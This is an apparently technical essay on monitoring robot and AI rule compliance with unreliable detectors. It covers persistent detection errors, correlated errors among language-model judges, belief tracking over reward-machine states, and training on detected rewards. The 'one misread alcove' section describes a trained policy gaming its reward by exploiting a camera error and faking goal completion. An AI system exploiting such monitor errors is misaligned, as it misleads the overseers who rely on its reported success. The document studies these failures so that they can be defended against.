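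Most image detectors are deterministic and consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the output seldom changes between frames unless the detector's score was close to its threshold. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows two examples from recorded drives. A laser-based detector lost a car for three steps in a row, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light. Elsewhere, the detector repeatedly mistook a group of objects, including a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles, for a vehicle until the viewing angle changed.

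Li and colleagues warn that repeated queries to a proposition detector also produce correlated errors, which is a problem for agents that update a belief after each query.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed violations

A simple model of bursts has two fault states. In the normal state, the detector is always right, and in the faulty state it is always wrong. If bursts last B steps on average, the detector leaves the faulty state with probability 1/B at each step. For an overall false-positive rate of α, it must enter the faulty state with probability

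s = α / (B(1 − α)).

The camera raises no false alarm in a safe run of T steps if it starts in the normal state and never leaves it, so

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − s)^(T − 1).

With α = 0.001 and B = 20, s is about 0.00005, and the probability of a false alarm in 1,000 steps is 5.0%, compared with 63% for independent errors.

Persistence has the opposite effect on missed violations, making them more likely. Let β be the miss rate, and let misses also last B steps on average. The camera misses all m steps of a violation if it is faulty at the first step and stays faulty throughout, which has probability β(1 − 1/B)^(m − 1). With β = 5%, a ten-step violation and B = 20, this is 3.2%. If misses were independent, the probability would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³.

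| Zone rule | Independent | Bursts of 20 steps on average | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm in 1,000 safe steps, α = 0.001 | 63% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Ten-step violation missed, β = 5% | 10⁻¹³ | 3.2% | 5% |

The expected number of false reports in 1,000 safe steps is one in all three columns. A single false report raises the alarm, so a burst of 20 has the same effect as one isolated error. Because there are far fewer bursts than there would be isolated errors, bursts make a false alarm less likely. But they make a missed violation more likely, because the camera misses a violation only if it is wrong at every step of it. Even if misses last only three steps on average, the camera misses 0.13% of ten-step violations, over ten billion times as many as the formula for independent errors predicts.

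An operator who evaluates the camera by its false alarms could therefore badly misjudge it, because a camera whose errors stay the same from step to step raises no false alarms for months and still misses one violation in twenty.

Under the other rules too, persistence makes an error less harmful where one wrong report is enough to change the verdict, and more harmful where many wrong reports have to coincide. Under "eventually goal", it reduces false reports of success but makes the detector more likely to miss a long visit to the goal. Having staff repeat their permission three times, as advised earlier, also stops helping when errors persist. If the recogniser cannot understand one nurse's accent, the chance of missing all three repetitions stays at 30% instead of falling to 2.7%.

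### What still holds without independence

The sum bound Tε does not assume independence, so it still holds, but it is very loose for the bursty camera, giving 100% when the true probability is 5%. The product bound also holds for this camera, because the probability of an error after a series of correct steps is 0.00005, well below α. Under the zone rule, the probability of a missed violation is still at most β times the true violation probability, where β is the miss rate at the first step of a violation, and it equals this limit when misses are frozen.

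When errors persist from step to step, formulas that multiply per-step rates, such as β^m and (1 − α)^T, no longer hold. The calculation of how many test samples a detector needs also no longer holds. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 independent samples without an error. If the samples are consecutive frames and errors come in bursts of 20, it takes about 60,000 frames, and the tester has to know the burst length.

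*The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a car's perception is safe enough, deals with the same gap. The dangerous event is a sequence of frames with errors, but developers measure errors one frame at a time. The argument therefore needs a "linking expression" that uses the per-frame error rates to bound the probability of the sequence. This expression can differ between conditions such as rain and clear weather, because the cause of the errors affects how they repeat.

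### Giving the Markov chain a memory

The joint chain for the robot and both automata assumed that detection errors depend only on the current state of the world. Bursts violate this assumption, but the chain becomes exact again if its state also includes the fault state h. At each step, h moves to h′ with probability H(h′ | h), and each fault state has its own confusion matrix C_h. The probability of moving from (x, q, q̂, h) to (x′, q′, q̂′, h′) is

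Σ_a π(a | x, q̂) P(x′ | x, a) · H(h′ | h) · Σ_m C_h′(m | L(x′)),

where the last sum again includes only the reports that take q̂ to q̂′. The policy cannot depend on h, because the robot doesn't know when its detector is faulty. With two fault states, the earlier chain of 4,500 states grows to 9,000.

For the robot waiting at the ward door, this changes the answer considerably. With permission arriving at each step with probability p = 0.01 and independent false reports at α = 0.001, the robot entered too early 9% of the time. Suppose the false reports now come in bursts of 20. If the recogniser starts in the normal state, the old formula applies with s in place of α:

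(1 − p)s / (p + (1 − p)s) ≈ 0.49%.

There is also a 0.1% chance that the recogniser is already faulty when the robot arrives, which brings the total to about 0.6%. The model without memory overstated the risk by a factor of 15.

For frozen errors, h never changes during the run, so one can solve the chain once for each fault state and average the results. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats the causes of errors similarly, using a separate perception model for each environment condition. If the robot can move away from the source of the fault, H should also depend on the robot's position.

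The extra parameters have to come from continuous recordings. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a car's missed detections with a two-state chain. They described the chain by the long-run probability of each state and the average time spent in a state, and tried average times of up to ten seconds.

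### How long misses last on video

In *Beyond Region Memory*, Wang, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran an image detector, YOLOv12-m, on videos of emergency intubations, in which clinicians use a handheld camera to find the vocal cords. They labelled every frame, at about 30 frames per second, and counted a miss when the detector reported nothing or its box overlapped too little with the correct one. The Harborview set has 24 videos with 8,931 frames, and the SNUBH set, from a different hospital, has 23 videos with 13,230 frames.

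| | Harborview | SNUBH |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 10.6% | 41.9% |
| Runs of 1–3 missed frames | 86 | 341 |
| Runs of 4–10 missed frames | 32 | 124 |
| Runs of more than 10 missed frames | 12 | 97 |

If misses were independent at these rates, a run would last more than three frames with probability β³. In Harborview, that is about one run in 840, but 44 of the 130 runs lasted that long. In SNUBH, independence would give an average of less than one run of over ten frames in the whole set, but there were 97.

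Part of this persistence may come from differences between videos. The miss rates are averages over videos, so if the detector failed on almost every frame of one patient, long runs of misses would occur even if misses in neighbouring frames were independent within each video. This makes little difference to a monitor, because the error still persists throughout that patient's video. The strict definition of a miss matters more, because a badly placed box counts as a miss even though it might be good enough to decide whether the vocal cords are visible.

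The two-state model fits these runs only roughly. Dividing approximate counts of missed frames by the number of runs gives an average length of about seven frames in Harborview and ten in SNUBH. With those averages, the model's constant chance of a run ending at each frame implies that about a third of runs would last three frames or fewer, but nearly two thirds do. The detector seems to have both brief flickers and much longer failures, so a model with a separate fault state for each would be more realistic.

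Long runs of missed frames are also harder to correct. Wang and colleagues' own system tracks points on the tissue through these frames. In SNUBH, it recovered the target in 53% of the frames in the shortest runs and 18% in the longest.

How much a run of detection errors matters depends on the system that receives the detections. In a driving scenario described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's tracking software deletes its record of a stopped car ahead after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. An engineer can't determine from the average miss rate alone how often fourteen misses occur in a row.

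### Waiting for several detections

Engineers often suppress stray detections with a filter. A simple filter raises the alarm only after k consecutive detections, and a majority filter raises it when more than half of the last n readings are detections. The table compares both with an unfiltered camera, using the same rates and ten-step violation as before, with bursts averaging 20 steps.

| | Independent | Bursty | Frozen |
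|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm in 1,000 safe steps** | | | |
| One report | 63% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Three in a row | 0.0001% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Three of the last five | 0.0006% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| **Ten-step violation missed** | | | |
| One report | 10⁻¹³ | 3.2% | 5% |
| Three in a row | 0.06% | 3.9% | 5% |
| Three of the last five | under 0.0001% | 3.9% | 5% |

With independent errors, either filter practically eliminates false alarms. With bursts, it removes only 10% of them, because 90% of bursts last at least three steps. Cutting false alarms by 90% would take about 45 reports in a row. Bursts also weaken the earlier plan to wait for five reports anywhere in the run, raising its false-alarm rate from 0.36% to about 4%.

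The filter delays detection whether or not it helps. Getting three reports in a row takes at least three steps. If misses are independent, it takes 3.3 steps on average at a miss rate of β = 5% and 6.4 steps at β = 30%. A two-step violation can never raise the alarm. A three-step violation goes undetected 14% of the time at β = 5%, compared with about 0.01% for a camera without a filter. The majority filter handles isolated misses better. At β = 30%, it catches 84% of five-step violations, while the filter that requires three reports in a row catches 55%.

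Such a filter would be useless for *permit*, which lasts only one step, because the robot would ignore every real permission and could respond only to consecutive false detections.

Filters can also keep a detection when the detector briefly loses it. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps an object for at most two missed frames. In pilot tests, windows of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) combines both kinds of filter, requiring a minimum number of consecutive frames to start a warning and another minimum to end it. This helped considerably on real camera data with hand-labelled objects, but only a little when the software had to find the objects itself and sometimes split or swapped them.

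A second look helps more if the viewpoint or sensor changes, for example if the robot moves a metre to the side or compares the camera with a floor sensor. Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that stores suspected false detections and exploits the fact that they rarely move and usually disappear when the viewing angle changes. This raised a standard tracking score, where 100 is perfect, from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Modelling persistent misses as well accounted for 0.2 and 1.3 points of the final scores.

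### Asking a language model again

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so asking the same question twice can give different results. Taking the majority of several answers reduces random errors, but not errors the model makes every time it is asked. If each answer were independently wrong with probability 10%, a majority of five would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. If the model instead always misread 8% of the situations and made only occasional random errors in the rest, for the same total of 10%, the majority would be wrong 8% of the time, and more votes could not reduce that.

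Repeated votes make the verdict more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language models graded answers up to 50 times each. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% agreement took eleven votes. These figures measure agreement with the model's own majority, which can be wrong.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight open-weight models answer each of 1,171 mathematics, science and other exam questions eight times, and compared their answers with the correct ones. Voting over the repeated answers removed about a quarter of the errors on the main mathematics benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% for models that reason at length before answering and 9% for those that do not. On the multiple-choice questions, two wrong answers by the same model to the same question were identical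 59% to 77% of the time, and turning reasoning on raised this share in every comparison. For a proposition that is either true or false, all wrong answers are identical, so the correct answer cannot win the vote through wrong votes splitting among several alternatives.

Larger models do not necessarily solve this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its most likely response and in all 15 random samples. Across nine models of different sizes, these consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. However, different models often made consistent errors on different questions. Of the questions that one model consistently got wrong, a larger model from another company made the same consistent error on only 9.6%.

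That suggests asking several models, but their errors also overlap. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With frozen errors ρ is 1, and any number of repetitions counts as one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ = 0.21 for ten language models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found ρ = 0.39 for nine models from seven families, worth about 2.2.

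Kohli's nine model judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Their majority vote was right on 72% of the items, about the same as the best single model, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. People also disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Still, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

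## Tracking a probability over automaton states

Filters, repeated questions and votes each produce a single label, which the automaton treats as certain. A robot can instead keep a belief, a probability for each automaton state the run might truly be in, and update it after every report. Its log would then show "permitted, 91%" where an ordinary monitor shows only "permitted".

The idea is older than reward machines. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) credits an early version to Stoller and colleagues, whose monitor skipped some of a program's events to save computing time. The researchers filled the gaps with a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states are seen only through uncertain observations, and computed the probability that the program satisfied its specification.

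### What one report is worth

A belief starts from Bayes' rule. Let q be the prior, the probability that a proposition is true at a step before the detector reports anything. After a report, the probability becomes

P(true | reported) = (1 − β) q / ((1 − β) q + α (1 − q)),

and if the detector stays silent, it becomes

P(true | not reported) = β q / (β q + (1 − α)(1 − q)).

By Bayes' rule, a report from the coffee sensor of Parac and colleagues is correct only 65% of the time when α = β = 1% and 2 of the office grid's 108 cells have coffee. In 10,800 visits to random cells, the agent would be at a coffee cell 200 times, and the sensor would fire on 198 of those visits. It would also fire by mistake on 106 of the other 10,600 visits, so only 198 of its 304 reports would be correct. Silence is much more conclusive, because only 2 of the 10,496 silent visits would be to a coffee cell.

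The 65% depends on the prior as much as on the sensor. An agent that knows it is next to the coffee machine could reasonably start from a prior of 50%, which would make the same report 99% reliable. Parac and colleagues estimate each prior from how often the proposition occurs in the environment, so the prior does not change as the agent moves.

### Updating the belief

Let b_t(q) now be the probability that the true automaton state is q after t steps, and let P(ℓ | m) be the probability that ℓ is the true set of propositions when the detector reports m. If the propositions are independent, P(ℓ | m) is a product of the probabilities from Bayes' rule. The new belief is

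b_(t+1)(q′) = Σ_q b_t(q) · Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | m),

where the second sum includes only the sets ℓ that take the automaton from q to q′. In words, each state passes its probability on to its possible successors, in proportion to how likely the detector's report makes each transition.

This example uses the task of fetching coffee and then going to the office, without the decorations. The office occupies one cell, so a report from an equally good office sensor is correct 48% of the time. The first two steps below come from Parac and colleagues, and the third adds an office report.

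| Step | Sensor that fires | No coffee yet | Has coffee | Delivered | Detected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% | no coffee yet |
| 2 | coffee | 34.9% | 65.1% | 0.0% | has coffee |
| 3 | office | 34.9% | 33.8% | 31.3% | delivered |

The agent has made the delivery only if both reports are correct, and the probability of that is about 0.651 × 0.481, or 31%. An automaton that treats both reports as true would record the task as finished, although the agent has probably not delivered anything.

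### Three ways to estimate the state

Li and colleagues compared three methods:

- *Naive* takes the most likely set of propositions at each step and feeds it to the automaton. Its estimate is the detected automaton state.
- *Independent Belief Updating* (IBU) uses the formula above, with a detector that gives a probability for each possible set.
- *Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM) skips the propositions. A model, such as a recurrent neural network, reads the whole history of the run and outputs a belief over automaton states directly.

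To define the correct answer, they proved that an agent with a reward machine and an unreliable detector faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each observation depends on the state but may not reveal it. The hidden state is the pair (x, q) of world state and true automaton state. It changes as in the joint Markov chain, but without the detected automaton state. The best possible agent would therefore act on the probability of each pair given everything it has observed.

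A better detector therefore cannot improve the best possible policy. Li and colleagues assume that the detector computes its output from the agent's own observations and actions, so an agent with unlimited memory and computing power could do without it. A separate sensor would count as an additional observation. A good detector can still determine whether a real agent learns the task.

Access to the true labels can improve the best policy only if the agent cannot see the full state of the world. In the paper's example, a hidden state stays fixed for the whole run and determines which of two actions earns a reward. The observations contain no information about this state, so the agent can only guess. Access to a true label that holds in just one of the hidden states would show the agent which action to choose from the first step.

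Li and colleagues call a method *consistent* if, with an ideal detector, it always gives the correct probability of each automaton state given the history. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the full state, because an ideal detector then makes no errors, but only TDM is consistent under partial observability.

Naive fails because it cannot represent a probability of 50%. IBU's problem comes from absorbing states. Suppose the hospital robot is parked in a corridor that has a 50% chance of being in the patient zone, so P(violated) should be 50%. A minute later, the robot sees a sign showing that the corridor has never been part of the zone, so P(violated) should drop to zero. But IBU can only move probability along the automaton's transitions, and no transition leaves "violated", so P(violated) stays at 50% or higher whatever the detector reports about the current step.

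TDM is consistent almost by definition, because its model can output any belief for any history. Consistency guarantees only that a perfect model exists, so training may still fail to produce it.

### Digging for gold

IBU also fails for a reason unrelated to absorbing states being final. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. The four rightmost cells of its grid contain gold, and two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot cannot tell the two apart and has only an estimate, for each cell, of the probability that digging there yields gold.

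In one cell the estimate is 0.3. After one dig, the robot's belief that it has gold is 0.3, which is correct. After a second dig in the same cell, IBU raises the belief to 0.51, and after k digs it is

1 − 0.7^k.

After ten digs in the same cell, IBU computes a 0.97 probability of having found gold, because it treats every dig as a new draw. The correct probability is still 0.3, since digging again cannot change whether the cell contains gold.

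The trained agents behaved accordingly. The IBU agent dug repeatedly in the same places before going to the depot. The Naive agent dug in a cell with an estimated 0.6 probability of gold, treated the gold as certain and left, but the cell contained pyrite. For TDM, Li and colleagues used a rule that updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell. The TDM agent dug in several different cells, which actually improves the odds of finding gold.

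The same problem arises in a more complicated form with the coffee sensor. Parac and colleagues let the agent push against a wall, so it stays in one cell while the sensor fires three times. Their update, IBU, raises the belief that the agent has coffee from 65% to 88% and then 96%. They call this an overestimate because the agent learned nothing new by staying in the same cell.

That is true if the sensor's errors are frozen, and the belief should then stay at 65%. If the errors are independent from one report to the next, the second report is new evidence about the same cell. The odds of coffee are 1 to 53 before any report, and each report multiplies them by 99, so two reports should give a belief of 99.5%. IBU's 88% is wrong in both cases, and would be correct only if coffee appeared and disappeared at random between steps.

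Updating once per cell works in a small grid. But with camera images, no two situations are identical, so the designer would have to decide which ones are similar enough to share an error. Li and colleagues developed TDM so that a model could learn this from data.

### Red lights and dirty kitchens

Li and colleagues tested the methods in three larger environments. In each, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour labelled with the true propositions and automaton states. All agents received the true rewards during training, so any odd behaviour came from the state estimates, not a faulty reward.

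| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | cleans the kitchen | stays outside | cleans the kitchen |
| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

In *Traffic Light*, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. It receives a penalty at the end if it has run a red light. Its only camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "not red". The Naive agent's estimated state therefore never records a violation, and the agent learned to cross in reverse to save time. If the light were red 40% of the time, the probability of at least one violation in two such crossings would be 64%, while the Naive estimate would still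 be zero. The IBU and TDM estimates reflected the risk, and their agents learned to face the light and wait.

The *Kitchen* results are the opposite. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and has three chores, each of which is already done with probability 1/3. It can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen, and opening the door slightly reduces its reward. IBU treats each step in the foyer as a new chance that a chore is done, so its probability for each chore after t steps is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, it puts the probability that all three are done at 95%, but the correct figure is 1/27, or less than 4%. The agent wandered around outside the kitchen and never went in.

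The Naive agent cleaned the kitchen only because its error happened to be useful. It rounded every probability of 1/3 down to "not done", went in to do the chores, and then saw which ones were necessary.

In *Colour Matching*, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour is named in an instruction and then drive to a portal. Agents learned the task with all three methods, although only TDM estimated the automaton state well on random test runs. The detectors were least certain when the car was around the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar. A trained agent could remove this uncertainty by driving closer.

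TDM agents learned about as fast as agents with perfect labels and reached similar rewards. Recurrent networks that did not use the reward machine made little progress in any environment. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the researchers kept training the detectors on new data from the agent's own runs, so a shortage of data does not explain why Naive and IBU failed. When GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, served as the detector in Traffic Light without any task-specific training, Naive and IBU were nearly as accurate as they were with the purpose-built detectors.

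TDM requires someone to label runs with the true automaton state, and to repeat the labeling for every new rule. Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may occur too rarely to learn. For a safety rule, the rarest transition is usually the one into "violated", so the model has the fewest examples of the state that matters most.

### Letting later reports correct earlier ones

IBU's difficulty with absorbing states has a remedy that doesn't require a new model for each rule. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use the update

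b_(t+1)(q′) ∝ Σ_q b_t(q) · Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | q) · C(m | ℓ),

where the second sum again includes only the sets that take q to q′. C is the detector's confusion matrix, P(ℓ | q) is a separate prior for each automaton state, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

If the prior is the same in every automaton state, this formula reduces to IBU. If the prior differs between states, a report that would be surprising in one state lowers the probability of that state, even if it is absorbing. The prior can also include physical facts. In one of their environments, a robot arm must unlock a drawer before opening it, so a false report of "drawer open" while the drawer is probably locked has little effect on the belief.

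Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the method with labels from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The table gives the success rates of the trained robot arm.

| Task | Naive | IBU | State-dependent prior | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
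| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

IBU did no better than trusting every label, so keeping probabilities was not enough by itself. The gain came from the added knowledge about the environment. This gain was smallest where the labels were good, and in two other environments with more reliable labels, all the methods performed about equally. Locking up was the hardest task because it depends on recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, for which the labels were least reliable.

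These are success rates of policies, and a policy can succeed with a poor belief, as the car in Colour Matching did. The method also needs priors and each proposition's error rates. In these experiments, the priors came from experts, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured the error rates on labelled runs.

### Learning the reward machine as well

In the methods so far, the agent knows the automaton and is unsure only of its current state. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine itself from unreliable labels.

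The agent starts with a machine that has no useful transitions and collects runs. At each step of a run, Prob-IRM has a probability that each proposition is true, and it samples true or false accordingly. It repeats this to produce several versions of the run with definite truth values, ten in the 2026 implementation. A logic-based learning program then looks for a simple machine that is compatible with most of these versions. The program can ignore a version at a penalty, which lets it leave out an unlikely one that only reflects a sensor error. If the agent's final beliefs match the real outcomes of its runs too poorly, the program learns a new machine and the agent starts training again.

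The method assumes that each proposition is independent of the others given its own sensor's reading. It also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether a run has ended and whether it succeeded or failed, even though the labels are unreliable. A human supervisor could provide this information for a delivery. The assumption is much stronger for a safety rule, because someone who always knows whether the robot broke the rule doesn't need a detector during training.

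The 2024 experiments used three tasks in the office grid: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. Noise affected either the sensor for the first required event or all the sensors, and noisy sensors were correct with probability 90%, 80% or 50%. With noise on the first sensor only, Prob-IRM agents usually did about as well as agents with a handcrafted machine and the same noisy sensors. The exceptions were the coffee and mail task at 50% and the four-place task at 80% and 50%. With every sensor noisy, training at 50% did not finish within 24 hours, and Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at around 75%.

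In the extended October 2026 version, Parac and colleagues replaced the agent's table of values with a neural network and added a simulation in which the agent must touch floating coloured balls in a given order. They tested reports that were correct with probability 100%, 90% and 80%. Prob-IRM again performed nearly as well as the handcrafted machines, except on one difficult set of maps for the four-place task at 80%. A recurrent network without a reward machine solved none of the office tasks reliably, but it solved two of the three ball tasks, more slowly. An older method that assumes all labels are correct when learning machines did well in the office without noise and much worse with noise.

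At 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. Prob-IRM needs some successful runs with correct labels to learn from, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Even if only the required reports had to be correct, three would all be right 51% of the time and five only 33%.

A learned automaton can also contain an error that cannot be detected from runs in its current environment. If a task requires visiting both the coffee machine and the office, but the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, the simplest automaton that fits the successful runs checks only for the office. Its verdicts are correct until a second route opens that lets a run reach the office without passing the coffee machine.

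### A threshold on the probability of violation

Once the robot has a belief, a monitor can raise the alarm when P(violated) exceeds a threshold λ. The threshold can reflect how much worse it is to miss a violation than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the alarm is worth raising whenever P(violated) is above 1%.

A belief is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of violations, so that 2% of the runs with a belief of 2% broke the rule. If the belief is calibrated, less than a fraction λ of the runs that end with a belief below the threshold λ broke the rule. The probability of a violation given that none was reported is therefore below λ for any horizon, though longer runs may produce more alarms.

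In the ward-door example, someone gives permission with probability p = 0.01 at each step, and the recogniser has a false-positive rate of α = 0.001 and misses nothing. After the first report of permission, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 91% for "permitted". If the robot then enters, P(violated) is 9%, which matches the true violation probability found earlier. Using only the detected automaton state would give zero. An auditor could add up P(violated) over many entries to estimate how many were unlawful, even though the log contains no reported violations.

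The robot could also wait until the belief exceeds 99%. If staff keep giving permission at the same rate, a second report raises the belief to 99.2%, and the average wait doubles from 91 to 182 steps.

Both figures depend on the model's prior and on its assumption that detection errors are independent. At night, when staff give permission a tenth as often, a first report is correct only 50% of the time, but a robot that still uses the daytime prior assigns it a probability of 91%. If a radio in the corridor caused both reports, the second adds no evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 91% instead of rising to 99.2%.

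A poor model can distort the belief even when the detector reports nothing. Suppose a robot spends one step in 1,000 in the patient zone, in visits of ten steps, and its camera has α = 0.001 and β = 5%. After 10,000 steps without a report, IBU gives P(violated) = 39%, because it treats each step as a separate chance of a missed violation. If the misses are independent, the correct probability is practically zero, since the camera would have had to miss all ten steps of a visit. If the camera instead misses either every step of a visit or none, the correct probability is about 5%. With a threshold of 10%, the IBU monitor would raise an alarm on every long run, even if the robot never violated the specification.

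Parac and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own threshold, which ends a training episode once the belief in success or failure reaches 50%. When all the sensors were noisy, agents with the learned machine did better than agents with the perfect one. The perfect machine can jump straight from start to finish if coffee and office hold at the same step, so a little probability moved into "delivered" at every step, more than in the learned machine, and some episodes ended too early.

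A monitor may also need to act before a violation happens. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) distinguishes whether a fault has already occurred from the risk that one will. The equations for the joint Markov chain give v(z), the probability of a violation starting from state z. The current risk is the average of v(z), weighted by the belief in each z.

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) address the case where the exact model is unknown. They learn a hidden Markov model from simulated runs, with a lower and an upper limit for every transition probability. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within these limits would assign to the observations so far. They proved that, if the true model lies within the limits, this risk is never lower than the risk a monitor with the true model would report.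 Their monitors were also safer and more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the same amount of data. As in other interval models, wider limits lead to more false alarms.

To check calibration directly, an operator has to compare beliefs with true verdicts that people established independently. The required sample sizes are the same as for certifying a detector. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the runs below the threshold broke the rule, an operator needs at least 299 such runs, all without a violation.

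## Training a policy on detected propositions

A certified error rate describes the detector in the situations where it was tested, but training a robot on the detector's output changes which situations come up. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. If the reward depends on the detected trace, a run that the detector wrongly labels a success gets the same reward as a real success, so training makes both more common.

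The example of the robot at the nurses' station showed that a policy's average error rate depends on where it spends its time. When the reward is computed from detected propositions, the reward can also be wrong, and training steers the policy towards places where detection errors increase it. The agents that reversed through red lights did not have this problem, because they received true rewards during training and their only errors were in their state estimates.

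### How much a wrong reward can cost

Let S(π) be the probability that policy π truly satisfies the rule, Ŝ(π) the probability that its detected trace does, and D(π) the probability of a verdict error on its own runs. As with violation probabilities, S(π) and Ŝ(π) differ by at most D(π). Let π* be the policy with the highest true satisfaction and π̂ the policy with the highest reported satisfaction. Then:

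1. S(π*) ≤ Ŝ(π*) + D(π*), by the definition of D.
2. Ŝ(π*) ≤ Ŝ(π̂), because no policy has a higher reported satisfaction than π̂.
3. Ŝ(π̂) ≤ S(π̂) + D(π̂), again by the definition of D.

Putting the three lines together gives

S(π*) − S(π̂) ≤ D(π*) + D(π̂).

If training stops at a policy whose reported satisfaction is η below the maximum, the bound grows by η.

Both terms must be measured on runs of these two policies. The sum bound still gives D(π) ≤ Tε, but only if ε is the average error rate along the runs of π. If ε is 0.001 for both policies, a robot judged over 100 steps loses at most 20 percentage points in its probability of satisfying the specification. An error rate of 0.001 on a test set does not guarantee this limit.

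The only verdict errors that matter are successes of π* that the detector misses (line 1) and failures of π̂ that it reports as successes (line 3). Nobody knows π* in advance, but the argument also works with any other policy in its place, such as a hand-written controller. Developers can measure the detector's errors on that controller's runs and then bound how much worse the trained policy can do than the controller.

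### One misread alcove

Suppose the robot has to bring medicine to a desk, so its rule is F *goal*. Developers test the camera on 100,000 images and find 100 errors, a rate of 0.1%. All 100 errors occur on images of an alcove with the same sign as the desk, and the camera reports *goal* whenever the alcove is in view.

A policy that drives to the alcove and stays there has a reported satisfaction of 1 and a true satisfaction of 0. If the best policy that doesn't exploit the camera's errors delivers the medicine in 95% of runs, and the camera makes no errors on those runs, then D(π*) is 0 and D(π̂) is 1. True satisfaction falls by 95 percentage points, close to the bound of 100. Putting the test error rate into the product bound would have given false success in at most 9.5% of 100-step runs.

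The alcove makes up 0.1% of the test images but nearly all of what the trained robot sees. If no situation is more than C times as common under a policy as in the test data, the policy's error rate is at most C times the test error rate. Here C can reach 1,000, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The same camera with the same test result would do no harm if a locked door kept the robot out of the alcove.

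Training can quickly lead a policy to exploit such an error. Suppose that at first one run in 1,000 ends in the alcove and the rest are delivery attempts, 80% of which the camera reports as successful. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its reported success, the odds of going to the alcove grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 per round. After 31 rounds half the runs end there, and after 62 rounds 99.9% do.

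Training might not favor the honest policy even if that policy made every delivery. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 in the alcove, ten steps away, and 0.55 at the desk, 60 steps away.

### Random noise and the best policy

Random errors can be much less harmful. Let f and g again be the probabilities of a false alarm in a run that kept the rule and of a miss in a run that broke it. If both are the same for every policy, the earlier equation for the reported violation rate becomes

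Ŝ(π) = g + (1 − f − g) S(π).

When f + g is below 1, policies rank in the same order by reported satisfaction as by true satisfaction, so the same policy is best by both measures. When f + g equals 1, all policies have the same reported satisfaction, and when it is above 1, the ranking reverses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation for rewards on single answers.

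The noise still slows learning. With f = 30% and g = 20%, policies that truly succeed in 80% and 70% of runs have reported success rates of 60% and 55%. Telling them apart takes about five times as many runs as it would with a perfect detector.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affects training over time. In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks if 1 − f − g is positive, drifts if it is zero and grows if it is negative. As long as it is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. They trained a small language model to write Python programs, added artificial noise to the rewards, and found that improvement turned to decline at the point predicted by the theory.

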